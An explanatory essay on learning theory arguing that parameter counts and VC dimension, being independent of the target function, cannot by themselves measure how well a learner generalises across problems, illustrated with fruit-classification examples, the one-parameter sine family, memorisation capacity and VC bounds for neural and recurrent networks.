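# Why parameter count does not measure how well a learner generalises across problems

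## Generalising on one problem and across many

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. Two numbers are often used as proxies for it, or for the risk that it will fail. One is the parameter count, which is how many adjustable numbers a model has. The other is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that a type of model can label in every possible way. Both are fixed before anyone decides what the model will learn. Whether such numbers can measure how well a learner generalises depends on which of at least three meanings of "generalises" is intended.

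A small example shows the difference between generalising on one problem and generalising across many. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) imagine a newcomer to an island who must learn to pick tasty papayas by colour and softness. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) adapt the example to mangoes sold in Groningen and put both features on a scale from 0 to 1, with colour running from dark green to dark brown and softness from rock hard to mushy. Each mango is then a point in a square with sides of length 1. The input is that point, and the output is a label, tasty or not tasty.

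The target function, f, is the rule that gives the correct label for every point in the square. A problem is a target function together with a distribution D over inputs. D matters because a mistake about a kind of fruit that nobody stocks has no effect. The training sample consists of n fruits drawn independently from D, each with the label f assigns to it.

In real problems, the input does not always determine the label. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, any rule based on height alone is wrong for at least 40% of them. The fruit labels below have no such noise, so a perfect score is always possible in principle.

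To recover f from a sample, a learner must assume some form for the answer. An architecture is such a form with its numbers, the parameters, left open. One architecture is a straight line across the square, with one side labelled tasty. It multiplies colour by w₁ and softness by w₂, adds the two, and compares the result with a threshold b, so it has three parameters. Another is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes and the inside labelled tasty. It has four parameters, a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The hypothesis class of an architecture is the set of all functions that some setting of its parameters can express. For the first architecture, the class is all straight-line divisions of the square, and for the second it is all such rectangles. A neural network's class is defined the same way, with the connection weights as the parameters.

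A learner is the whole procedure that turns a sample into a predictor, including the architecture, the starting weights, the training algorithm and its settings. Two learners can share the rectangle architecture and still choose different rectangles from the same sample. One might choose the rectangle with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Another might choose the smallest rectangle that encloses all the tasty fruit in the sample, a rule that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set as an exercise. This second rule does well when f is itself a rectangle. By their bound, 351 fruits give it at least a 95% chance of an error no greater than 5%. But suppose the fruit is spread evenly over the square, and the tasty fruits are those whose colour and softness add up to more than 1, which is the upper half of the square cut along its diagonal. As the sample grows, the enclosing rectangle grows towards the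 whole square, so the learner ends up labelling everything tasty and is wrong half the time, although the class contains much better rectangles.

### What test error is made of

The training error of a predictor is the fraction of the training sample that it labels wrongly. Its test error is the probability that it mislabels a new fruit from the same problem. Computing the test error requires knowing f and D, so people estimate it on labelled fruit kept out of training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error.

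The gap between training and test error can be large even when the training error is zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that stores the label of every fruit in the sample and predicts "not tasty" for all other fruit. If half of all fruit is tasty, this predictor has a training error of zero and a test error of 50%, because it has learnt nothing about f beyond the sample.

A small gap between training and test error does not make a predictor accurate. A learner with an error of 40% in training and 41% on new data has a gap of only one percentage point, but it is nearly useless. Vocabulary is part of the trouble. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that a classifier generalises well when the gap is small, and add that this does not mean its error is small. Much of learning theory follows that usage, so a theorem about "good generalisation" may concern only the gap, even though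 someone choosing fruit cares about the test error.

Suppose the tasty fruits fill a central square with half the area of the larger square, and fruit is again spread evenly. No straight line can separate a region in the middle from everything around it. The best line runs along one edge of the inner square and classifies the strip outside that edge as not tasty and everything else as tasty. It misclassifies about 35% of fruit. This is the approximation error of the straight-line architecture on this problem, which is the error of the best function in the class. If a trained line has a test error of 41%, the remaining 6 points are estimation error, the extra error from ending up with a function other than the best one.

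Estimation error is easy to confuse with the generalisation gap. In the example, the gap is the 1-point difference between one predictor's performance on two sets of fruit, while the estimation error is the 6-point difference between two predictors' performance on the same problem.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a learner can miss the best function in its class. Statistical error arises because a finite sample represents the problem imperfectly. Optimisation error is the extra training error that results when the training algorithm stops short of the best available fit to that sample. Suppose some line misclassifies only 35% of the training sample, but the algorithm returns one that misclassifies 40%. The extra 5 points are optimisation error, which a better search might remove but more data would not. The other 35 points are approximation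 error, which only a different architecture can reduce.

Definitions of approximation error vary slightly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David include unavoidable noise in it, whereas von Luxburg and Schölkopf subtract the noise first; without noise the two definitions agree. Statisticians often speak of bias and variance instead, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that these are similar, not identical, to approximation and estimation error.

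### One target function or many

The error defined so far is for one predictor trained on one sample, so it may be low by chance. To describe the learner itself, we average the error over all samples of size n that the problem could produce. This average, R(A, f, n), is the expected test error of learner A on target function f with n training examples, for a fixed input distribution D. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines this quantity for a general problem. Plotting R(A, f, n) against n gives the learning curve. The database *LCDB 1.1* (2025) approximates the average using many splits of the data into training and test sets.

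The notation has to include n because learning curves can cross. One learner may do better than another on small samples and worse on large ones, and Viering and Loog point out that a single summary number hides this. The shape of a learner's curve also depends on its environment. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows this with a model that keeps the learner fixed and changes only the statistics of the environment. When K cases are equally frequent, the error above the achievable minimum falls exponentially, as e^(−n/K), but when a few cases are common and most are rare, following Zipf's law, it falls more slowly, as a power of n.

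R(A, f, n) answers a question about one target. People who ask whether an architecture "generalises well" frequently have a broader question in mind: how well does it do on the various things that someone might ask it to learn? Answering that takes one more ingredient, a task distribution Q, which gives each target function a probability of coming up. The performance of A across problems is then

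R(A, Q, n) = Σ_f Q(f) · R(A, f, n),

with an integral in place of the sum when the targets form a continuum. The learner starts afresh on every f, with a new sample of n examples, and brings to each only what its design already contains. Viering and Loog call the corresponding curve the problem-average learning curve. The more general version, in which Q ranges over whole problems and the inputs may vary as well, is the starting point of Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. In his example, a system that will spend its life recognising faces has a Q concentrated on face-recognition problems, and one meant for handwriting has a different Q.

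The two fruit architectures show how much depends on this choice. Let Q contain just two targets, the central square and the diagonal split. Suppose both learners pick the function with the fewest training mistakes, and the sample is large enough to make estimation error negligible. The remaining error is approximation error, which can be calculated geometrically. The best rectangle for the diagonal split covers the fruits whose colour and softness both exceed one third, and it misclassifies one fruit in six.

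| | Straight line | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 | 4 |
| VC dimension | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest error, central square | 35% | 0% |
| Lowest error, diagonal split | 0% | 17% |

If the central square comes up with probability q, the line has an average error of about 0.35q and the rectangle about 0.17(1 − q). The two are equal when q is roughly 0.32. The rectangle generalises better across problems when q is above that value, and the line does when q is below it. The first two rows of the table do not depend on q. Without a value for q, there is no answer to which architecture generalises better across problems, however carefully each is measured.

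Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a general formula for performance, the inner product of two lists indexed by the possible targets. One list describes the learning algorithm and the other describes the world, so performance depends on how well they line up. If all targets are equally likely, every learner performs equally well on inputs outside its sample.

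A third, separate meaning of generalisation concerns covariate shift, in which the inputs come from a new distribution but the target function f stays the same. For example, the best straight line for the central square calls every fruit with a colour value above about 0.15 tasty. If the stall then receives only very mushy fruit, with softness above 0.85, none of it is tasty, but the predictor still recommends 85% of it. Its error rises from 35% to 85%, although neither f nor the predictor has changed. Performance across problems is different because f changes and the learner trains again each time. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list a fixed distribution among the standard assumptions of learning theory, so the theory's usual guarantees do not cover covariate shift.

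### The claim about size

Parameter count and VC dimension depend only on the architecture and the space of possible inputs. They are the same for every target function, so neither can, by itself, distinguish a learner that suits a family of target functions from one that does not.

For parameter counts this is visible in the arithmetic. Jiao and colleagues give the count for a standard fully connected network with a single output, L layers of weights (L at least 2), W units in every hidden layer and d input features:

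(L − 2)W² + LW + Wd + 1.

A network for the fruit stall with one hidden layer of three units has L = 2, W = 3 and d = 2, hence 13 parameters. This number is the same whether the islanders like their papayas soft, hard or somewhere in between, because the formula does not include f. The VC dimension is harder to compute, but it is also independent of f, because its definition covers all possible labellings of a set of inputs, regardless of which one is correct.

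von Luxburg and Schölkopf see both an advantage and a drawback in this indifference. A bound based on VC dimension holds for every distribution, which is worth having when the distribution is unknown, but it takes no account of whatever is particular to the problem at hand. What such a bound limits is how far test error is likely to exceed training error. Whether the test error is actually small, as Baxter remarks of the standard theorem, depends on the choice of hypothesis class, and a bad choice rules out a small error altogether.

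The rectangle learner that minimises training mistakes and the one that encloses all the tasty fruit have the same architecture, with four parameters and a VC dimension of 4. Any score based only on those two numbers would therefore be the same for both learners. But on the diagonal split, with plenty of data, the first learner's error approaches 17% and the second's approaches 50%.

Parameter count could still be a useful predictor if larger models consistently did better for a particular Q, or for a range of Qs that resembles the work people actually give to learners, as they might. But this pattern would depend on both the learners and the Q, and how far it extends would have to be tested by experiment.

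## What a parameter count measures

In linear regression, an exact formula gives part of the test error from the parameter count. The predictor outputs a number instead of a label. It multiplies each of p input features by a coefficient and adds the results, and least squares picks the p coefficients that minimise the average squared difference between predictions and observed outputs. Suppose the target function also has this form, and each observed output is the correct value plus independent noise with variance s².

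The n outputs in the sample form a point in n-dimensional space, and noise shifts that point along each of the n directions, by s² in squared distance on average. The model's possible predictions for the n inputs form a flat p-dimensional slice of that space. Least squares picks the point in the slice nearest to the observed point, which removes the noise in n − p directions and keeps it in the other p. The remaining noise produces an expected squared error of ps² in total, or s²p/n per example. With ten coefficients, 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, estimation adds 0.1 to the error.

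*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) describes this as the most standard case, in which the inputs are fixed and the error is measured on those same inputs. If the inputs are instead drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, the figure becomes s²p/(n − p − 1), or about 0.11 here.

The 0.1 does not depend on the values of the ten true coefficients. It covers only estimation error. Badly chosen features would add approximation error, which p does not determine.

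The same geometry explains why training error is too optimistic. Least squares absorbs p directions' worth of noise from the training outputs, so the expected training error is s²(1 − p/n), or 0.9. On fresh outputs at the same inputs it is s²(1 + p/n), or 1.1. The gap is 2s²p/n. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed in the early 1970s, extends this correction to other models:

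AIC = 2k − 2 log L,

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the highest probability (or probability density) that any setting of them gives to the training data. Lower values are better. For linear regression with known noise variance, ranking models by AIC is the same as ranking them by training error plus 2s²p/n, which in the example is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1.

Outside linear regression, the correction is approximate and holds only under several conditions. The examples must be independent, and there must be many per parameter. The true distribution must belong to the model family or lie close to it, and the fitting procedure must find the maximum of L. Near the best setting, every small change to the parameters must change the model's predictions. Large neural networks often have more parameters than examples, and they also violate the last condition, for reasons that can be seen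 in a very small model.

Parameter counting has nevertheless spread well beyond the models that meet these conditions. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) traces the idea of defining simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters back at least to Harold Jeffreys in 1939. In *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, Boué (2019) observes that practitioners commonly use the count as a proxy for how much a model can express, a habit he traces loosely to criteria such as AIC.

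### One parameter that fits any labelling

*A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) describes a counterexample that Burges credits to E. Levin and J. S. Denker. The architecture takes a number x and outputs the sign of sin(ax). Its only parameter is a, and a larger a makes the wave oscillate faster. Burges uses the inputs 1/10, 1/100 and so on, but the example is easier to follow with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

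sin(ax) is positive when the whole part of ax/π is even and negative when it is odd. If a = 11π, then ax/π is 11x. In binary, 11 is written 1011, which stands for 8 + 2 + 1.

| Input x | 11x | Whole part | Binary digit of 11 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5.5 | 5 (odd) | twos place: 1 | minus |
| 1/4 | 2.75 | 2 (even) | fours place: 0 | plus |
| 1/8 | 1.375 | 1 (odd) | eights place: 1 | minus |

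The signs match the digits because halving a binary number moves every digit one place to the right, and a whole number is odd exactly when its last digit is 1. Any other labelling works the same way, with 1 for each minus and 0 for each plus in the twos, fours and eights places of a/π. A 1 in the ones place keeps ax/π from being a whole number, which would make the sine zero. A fourth input, 1/16, needs one more digit, and inputs can be added this way without limit, so the VC dimension of this one-parameter family is infinite.

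The learner finds out nothing about the fourth label by fitting the first three this way. Both a = 11π and a = 27π give the same first three signs, but the sign at 1/16 is plus for 11π and minus for 27π, because 11 is 01011 in binary and 27 is 11011.

The family cannot produce every labelling of every set of inputs. Burges shows, for example, that it cannot give the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels plus, plus, minus, plus. Adding 2π to a changes none of these labels, so it is enough to consider a between 0 and 2π. The first two labels require a to be between 0 and π/2, and the third requires it to be above π/3. Then 4a is between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative, so the fourth label must be minus.

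Boué extends the trick from labels to data of any kind. He rounds each value in a dataset to 8 binary digits and joins all the digits into one long number between 0 and 1. Doubling that number and dropping the whole-number part shifts its digits one place to the left, so every eight doublings bring the next value to the front. He then turns this procedure into a smooth formula with one parameter, and finds values of that parameter that reproduce drawings of animals, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world" and small colour pictures.

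To store a thousand 8-bit values, a single parameter needs about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal ones. An ordinary 32-bit number can hold at most four such values. If a parameter can be a real number of unlimited precision, the number of parameters does not limit how much data a model can hold. A parameter that stores data this way is only a copy of it in another notation, so Boué expects it not to generalise, and he confirms this on a time series.

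### Many parameters that do the work of one

The count can also be far too high. A predictor that multiplies its input by w₁, w₂ and w₃ in turn has three parameters, but its output is w₁w₂w₃x, so it can express exactly the same functions as a predictor with a single weight w. Fitted by least squares, the two predictors produce the same predictions and the same estimation error, s²/n, whereas the rule with p = 3 would give 3s²/n. AIC's last condition also fails, because doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged.

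Larger networks can have the same redundancy. Take 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and one output, with no operation between the layers except weighted sums. This network has 1,101,000 weights, yet everything it can compute is a weighted sum of the 100 inputs, which needs 100 coefficients. (The extra layers can still affect which function training arrives at when several fit equally well.)

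Practical networks put a nonlinear step between layers, which removes most of this redundancy. A common choice, the rectified linear unit, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias feeding into such a unit and halving the weight on its output leaves the network's function unchanged. If the fruit-stall network with three hidden units and 13 parameters uses these units, it therefore has three more parameters than its functions require.

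Even the straight line across the fruit square has no definite number of parameters. It is usually written with three, two weights and a threshold. But doubling all three gives the same line, and an angle and an offset are enough to specify the line and its tasty side. Both forms describe the same hypothesis class, which has a VC dimension of 3. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that the VC dimension of such linear classifiers equals the number of parameters, but this is true only when they are written in the usual form.

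If a model's parameters have unlimited precision, several can always be combined into one. For example, 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536 when their digits alternate. Nobody would want to train a model in this form, but the definition of a parameter count allows it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* argues that measures of a class's capacity have a certain objectivity because they do not depend on a particular parametrisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about the classical theorem on which classes are learnable. Under that theorem, learnability depends on the set of labellings a class can impose on finite samples, however its members are described.

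### Sharing weights across positions

In image networks, the choice of notation changes the count by a factor of more than 100,000. Suppose a layer turns one 32 by 32 grid of numbers into another. A dense layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output cells, for a total of 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A 3 by 3 convolution computes each output cell from the input cell at the same position and its eight neighbours, using the same nine weights at every position, so it has nine parameters, leaving out any constant term.

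A convolution is a special case of a dense layer. A 3 × 3 convolution on a 32 × 32 grid has nine weights, and a dense layer with 1,048,576 weights can compute the same outputs. All but 8,836 of the dense layer's weights are zero, and the rest are copies of the nine. There are fewer than 9 × 1,024 nonzero weights because cells at the edge have fewer neighbours.

Using only neighbouring cells cuts the parameter count from 1,048,576 to 8,836, and using the same weights everywhere cuts it further to 9. Both restrictions rule out functions that the dense layer could express, but the parameter count alone does not determine which functions remain. An architecture that first shuffled the input cells into a fixed random order and then applied the convolution would also have nine parameters, although it would combine cells from unrelated parts of the picture. The right kind of sharing reduces the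 number of training examples needed by an amount that depends on the problem.

### Total and active parameters

When a layer uses each of its weights once per input, the parameter count also measures how much computation the layer does per input. Two designs in modern language models change this relationship, one by raising the number of parameters relative to computation and the other by lowering it.

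A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model has 64 experts with 10 million parameters each, plus 50 million parameters that every token passes through, and the router selects two experts per token. The model has 690 million parameters in total, but only 70 million are active for any one token. Another token may use different experts, so the whole model has to be kept in memory. Its developers could truthfully describe it as either a 690-million-parameter or a 70-million-parameter model.

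Other models run one block several times, feeding its output back in as its next input. If a block of 100 million parameters runs 12 times, the model does 1.2 billion weight multiplications per token, as many as a model with 12 separate blocks of that size. The parameter count stays at 100 million however many times the block runs.

| | Parameters | Multiplications by a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer, 32 by 32 grid | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 per image |
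| 3 by 3 convolution, same grid | 9 | 8,836 per image |
| Mixture of experts | 690 million | 70 million per token |
| One block used 12 times | 100 million | 1.2 billion per token |

Repeating a step also changes which functions a model can express. Boué's step of doubling a number and dropping the whole-number part has a graph made of two straight pieces. Applying the step twice gives a graph with four pieces, and applying it ten times gives one with 1,024, with no additional parameters.

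### Bits per parameter

The sine family shows that a parameter can hold unlimited information in principle. On a computer, parameters have finite precision and training has to find their values, so how much they hold in practice has to be measured. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this using data with no general patterns to learn, so that a model could only memorise them.

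The researchers generated strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits of information and each string carries 704. No token helps to predict any other, so a model can do better than chance on a string only if it has stored something about it. The researchers trained small language models with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer, on datasets of different sizes for a million steps each. They measured how much each model had memorised by calculating how many fewer bits it would take to encode the training dataset with the model's predictions than without them.

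The models memorised small datasets of random strings completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off, at a level roughly proportional to the parameter count. Morris and colleagues estimate that this family of models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in their table, with 6.86 million parameters, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 of the strings.

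The proportion is rough. With 16-bit parameters, the figure for the 16 models in that table ranges from 2.9 to 3.9 bits, with an average of 3.51. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the added bits stored nothing. All these figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might store more.

The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on the experiment. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the same approach to small two-layer transformers, but trained them to store a random label for each input instead of a whole random string. They found about 0.785 bits per parameter, and capacity again grew roughly linearly with size. So a parameter count tracks storage within one family of models trained in one way, but converting it into bits takes a new measurement for each family and training method.

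Song and Ye then tested whether storage capacity determines what a model does when there is a pattern to learn, using division in remainder arithmetic. Modulo 5, for example, 3 divided by 2 is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8 leaves a remainder of 3. For the prime 113 there are 12,656 such problems, and the models trained on half of them. Storing those 6,328 answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or roughly 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter.

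Song and Ye found that models with capacity well above what the training answers required could still do well on unseen problems without any delay. One might expect such models to memorise the answers first and master unseen problems only later, which researchers call grokking, or never. For several primes, the smallest models to succeed were slightly too small to have stored the answers as a list, so they must have learned a more compact solution.

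Song and Ye attribute the delay, when it occurs, to how quickly a model memorises compared with how quickly it generalises. On random labels, the time a model needs to memorise a dataset grows exponentially with the share of its capacity that the dataset fills. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data for a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 for one that fills half. Smaller models therefore memorise slowly and tend to find the rule for division first. Larger ones memorise quickly, and the delay becomes consistent at roughly the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising. For the primes 197 and 199, no model size they tried showed a delay in all ten training runs.

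Song and Ye measure each model's storage capacity only on random answers, so the value is the same for division as for random answers. The time a model takes to generalise differs between tasks and has to be measured by training it on each one.

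## VC dimension: what it guarantees and what it leaves out

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the VC dimension around 1970 to determine when a low training error is evidence of a low test error. They defined it in terms of shattering.

A hypothesis class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of those inputs, it contains a function that produces that labelling. For example, straight lines across the fruit square shatter a set of three fruits at the corners of a triangle. With two labels, three fruits have eight possible labellings. A line can leave all three fruits on one side or separate any one fruit from the other two, and either side can be the tasty one, which covers all eight.

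No set of four fruits allows this. If the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the two at the ends of one diagonal could be tasty and the other two not. A line separating these pairs would also separate the diagonals, which is impossible because they cross. In any other arrangement, one fruit lies inside the triangle formed by the other three or on its edge, and no line can separate that fruit from all three.

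A class's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, which is 3 for lines. Lines cannot shatter three fruits in a row, since no line separates the middle one from both ends, but the VC dimension is still 3 because shattering one set of three is enough.

The growth function, N(m), is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any m inputs. For lines, N(3) is 8 and N(4) is 14, two short of the full 16. A theorem known as Sauer's lemma limits how fast N can grow once m passes the VC dimension d:

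N(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. Ten fruits have 1,024 labellings, and by this formula lines can produce at most 176 of them. A hundred fruits have about 10³⁰, and lines can produce at most 166,751. Below the VC dimension the growth is exponential, and above it the growth is only polynomial.

### From one function to a whole class

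If someone picks a function before seeing any data, its training error on n examples is an average over n independent trials, like the share of heads in n coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training error differs from the test error by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 1,000 examples, the chance of a difference above 5 percentage points is at most about 1.3%.

A learner picks its function after seeing the sample, however, and may pick one that fits by luck. To rule this out, a guarantee has to cover every function the learner could have picked. If the class has M functions, adding up their separate probabilities gives a limit of 2Me^(−2nε²). For an infinite class this sum is useless, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round the problem by imagining a second sample of the same size. If a function's error is nearly the same on both samples, it is probably close to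 the test error too. The two samples contain only 2n inputs, and two functions that label all of these alike have the same errors on them. So the number of cases to consider is at most N(2n), even when the class is infinite. von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the resulting bound as

P(some function in the class has a gap larger than ε) ≤ 2N(2n)e^(−nε²/4),

where the gap counts in either direction. If the VC dimension is finite, N(2n) grows polynomially while the exponential term shrinks, so the probability goes to zero. For lines, the formula gives 95% confidence that the gap is below about 11 percentage points with 10,000 fruits, and below about 4 with 100,000. The actual gap is usually much smaller.

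This bound establishes uniform convergence, which means that for every ε and δ there is a sample size n such that, for every target function and every distribution of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a training error within ε of its test error.

The VC guarantee requires a sample large enough for every target function, even if some targets would need fewer examples. It also limits only the gap between training error and error on new examples, so both could be 2% or both could be 45%.

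The fundamental theorem of statistical learning connects this property to the VC dimension. For problems with two labels, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David list several conditions that are all equivalent:

- The class has a finite VC dimension.
- The class has the uniform convergence property.
- Some learner can get within ε of the best function in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of examples that depends only on ε and δ.
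- Any learner that minimises training mistakes can do this.

In the quantitative version of the theorem, such a learner needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to constant factors. If the class contains the target function, the requirement drops to roughly d/ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

No learner can manage with far fewer examples across all problems, because of shattering. Suppose a class shatters a set of 2n inputs and the learner sees the labels of n of them. The class still contains every labelling of the other n, so the labels seen give no information about the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that any learner then has at least a one-in-seven chance of a test error of 1/8 or more for some target in the class and some distribution. The one-parameter sine family has infinite VC dimension, so it shatters some set of every size. No number of examples is therefore enough for all its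 targets, although some may be easy.

### Two classes with the same numbers

Two classes can have the same parameter count and VC dimension but suit different targets. A small example uses three-bit inputs, with all eight equally likely.

A linear threshold function with four parameters, w₁, w₂, w₃ and b, outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ is greater than b, and 0 otherwise. A parity function with an optional flip also has four parameters, but each is an on/off switch. Three switches select which bits to include, and the function outputs 1 if an odd number of the included bits are 1. The fourth switch, when on, reverses the output.

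Both classes shatter the set 000, 100, 010 and 001. In the parity class, the flip sets the label of 000, and each of the other switches then sets the label of the input that contains its bit. In the threshold class, b sets the label of 000, and each weight then sets the label of one other input. Neither class shatters five inputs. The parity class can't because it has only 16 functions, and five inputs have 32 labellings. Threshold functions correspond to planes that cut through a cube, and planes in three dimensions cannot shatter five points, for much the same reason that lines in two dimensions cannot shatter four. Both classes therefore have a VC dimension of 4.

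One target function, majority, is 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. It belongs to the threshold class, with all weights equal to 1 and b equal to 1.5. Another, three-bit XOR, is 1 when an odd number of bits are 1, so it belongs to the parity class.

The 16 parity functions are few enough to check against majority one by one:

| Parity function | Correct on majority | Correct when flipped |
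|---|---|---|
| No bits included (constant) | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Any one bit | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Any two bits | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| All three bits | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

A threshold function can match three-bit XOR on at most 6 of the 8 inputs, which can be shown geometrically. The inputs are the corners of a cube. On each face, XOR assigns 1 to both ends of one diagonal and 0 to both ends of the other, and no plane can separate two crossing diagonals. A threshold function must therefore make at least one mistake on each of the six faces. Each corner belongs to only three faces, so one mistake cannot cover all six. Two mistakes can if they are at opposite corners, and the reverse of majority achieves this, with mistakes only at 000 and 111.

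| | Linear threshold | Parity with flip |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 | 4 |
| VC dimension | 4 | 4 |
| Distinct functions on the eight inputs | 104 | 16 |
| Lowest error, majority | 0% | 25% |
| Lowest error, XOR | 25% | 0% |

With plenty of data, a learner that minimises training mistakes approaches these errors. The uniform convergence guarantee holds in all four cases, and the generalisation gap approaches zero. The 25-point difference is entirely approximation error, which the guarantee does not cover. Which class does better on average depends on which target comes up more often, as with the two fruit architectures.

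A finer measure of capacity would not determine which class to use either. N(8) is 104 for the threshold class and 16 for the parity class, so a bound based on the growth function itself is tighter for the parity class. But it is tighter by the same amount for both targets, and the parity class is the wrong one to use for majority.

### Random labels in place of true ones

Rademacher complexity is a measure of capacity that takes account of which inputs actually occur. To compute it on a fixed set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ, toss a fair coin for each one to get a random label σᵢ, either +1 or −1. Then find the function h in the class that agrees best with these labels, writing its outputs as +1 and −1 too. The average of this best agreement over all possible coin tosses is the empirical Rademacher complexity:

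E_σ [ max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

The quantity in the brackets is 1 when some function matches every random label, and 0 when the best function matches only half. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use a version that also averages over random draws of the inputs. In their bound, the test error exceeds the training error by at most twice this average, plus a term that shrinks as n grows.

For the eight 3-bit inputs, the calculation means going through all 256 possible labellings and finding the best match for each:

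| Best match in the class | Agreement | Labellings, threshold class | Labellings, parity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 104 | 16 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.75 | 144 | 128 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 112 |
| Average agreement | | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Nothing in this calculation uses the true labels. The complexities are 0.84 and 0.66 whether the target is majority, XOR or anything else.

Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs. Lines can match any labelling of three fruits arranged in a triangle, so their complexity on those fruits is 1. On three fruits in a row it is 0.83, because lines cannot match two of the eight labellings. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity are usually tighter than those based on VC dimension because they take the input distribution D into account, though they still ignore the target function f.

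### The VC dimension of neural networks

For a neural network, the VC dimension depends on the number of weights W, the number of layers L, and the type of unit. If the units are thresholds, which output 0 or 1, it is at most of order W log W however deep the network is. For rectified linear units (ReLUs), Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension possible with W weights and L layers lies between

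c · WL log(W/L) and C · WL log W,

where c and C are constants. Two networks with equally many weights can therefore have very different VC dimensions if one is much deeper.

The upper bound covers every ReLU network of the given size, but the lower bound shows only that some network reaches that level. To prove the lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues construct a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights, much as the sine family stores them in its one parameter. The first layer selects one of n stored numbers, and later layers read off its m digits in small blocks, so n weights can hold labels for n × m inputs. Most of the weights in this construction are near the input. The upper bound is lower for networks with most of their weights near the output, because depth then adds little.

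ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 50 layers and about 25 million parameters. *Is ERM enough?* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, puts its VC dimension above one billion. The slides do not derive this figure, which is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate from the WL formula, since 25 million parameters times 50 layers is 1.25 billion. ImageNet, the usual training set for this network, has about 1.3 million images. Because the VC dimension is hundreds of times larger than the sample, the bound on the gap between training and test error is above 100%, so it excludes nothing. Yet networks like this do well on new images. The slides add that widening hidden layers often improves generalisation, even though it makes these bounds worse.

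### The same parameters on longer inputs

The VC dimension also depends on which inputs are possible. If the stall sells only fruit of a single softness, all inputs lie on one line across the square. Straight-line divisions can then shatter two fruits but not three, so their VC dimension falls from 3 to 2, although the architecture still has three parameters.

This dependence is much stronger for networks that read sequences. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and uses the same weights at each step to update an internal state, so its parameter count is the same for a sequence of ten items as for one of ten thousand. Koiran and Sontag (1996), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that its VC dimension can still grow with the length of the input. For a network with w weights and S-shaped (sigmoid) units, reading sequences of length k, they found that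 the VC dimension can reach the order of wk and cannot exceed the order of w⁴k².

The lower bound comes from another digit-reading construction. The network begins with several numbers stored in its internal state. At each time step it applies Boué's doubling to every number, which brings the next binary digit to the front. The input sequence is all zeros except for one item, whose value selects a stored number and whose position selects the digit to output. A longer sequence lets the network read more digits. By Koiran and Sontag's count, a network with ten stored numbers needs about 140 weights. It shatters 1,000 sequences of length 102, and 10,000 sequences of length 1,002.

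The VC dimension grows more slowly with other types of unit. With linear units, it grows at most as w log k. For recurrent networks of threshold units, it also grows only logarithmically in k for fixed w, and if the inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, Koiran and Sontag's upper bound does not depend on k at all.

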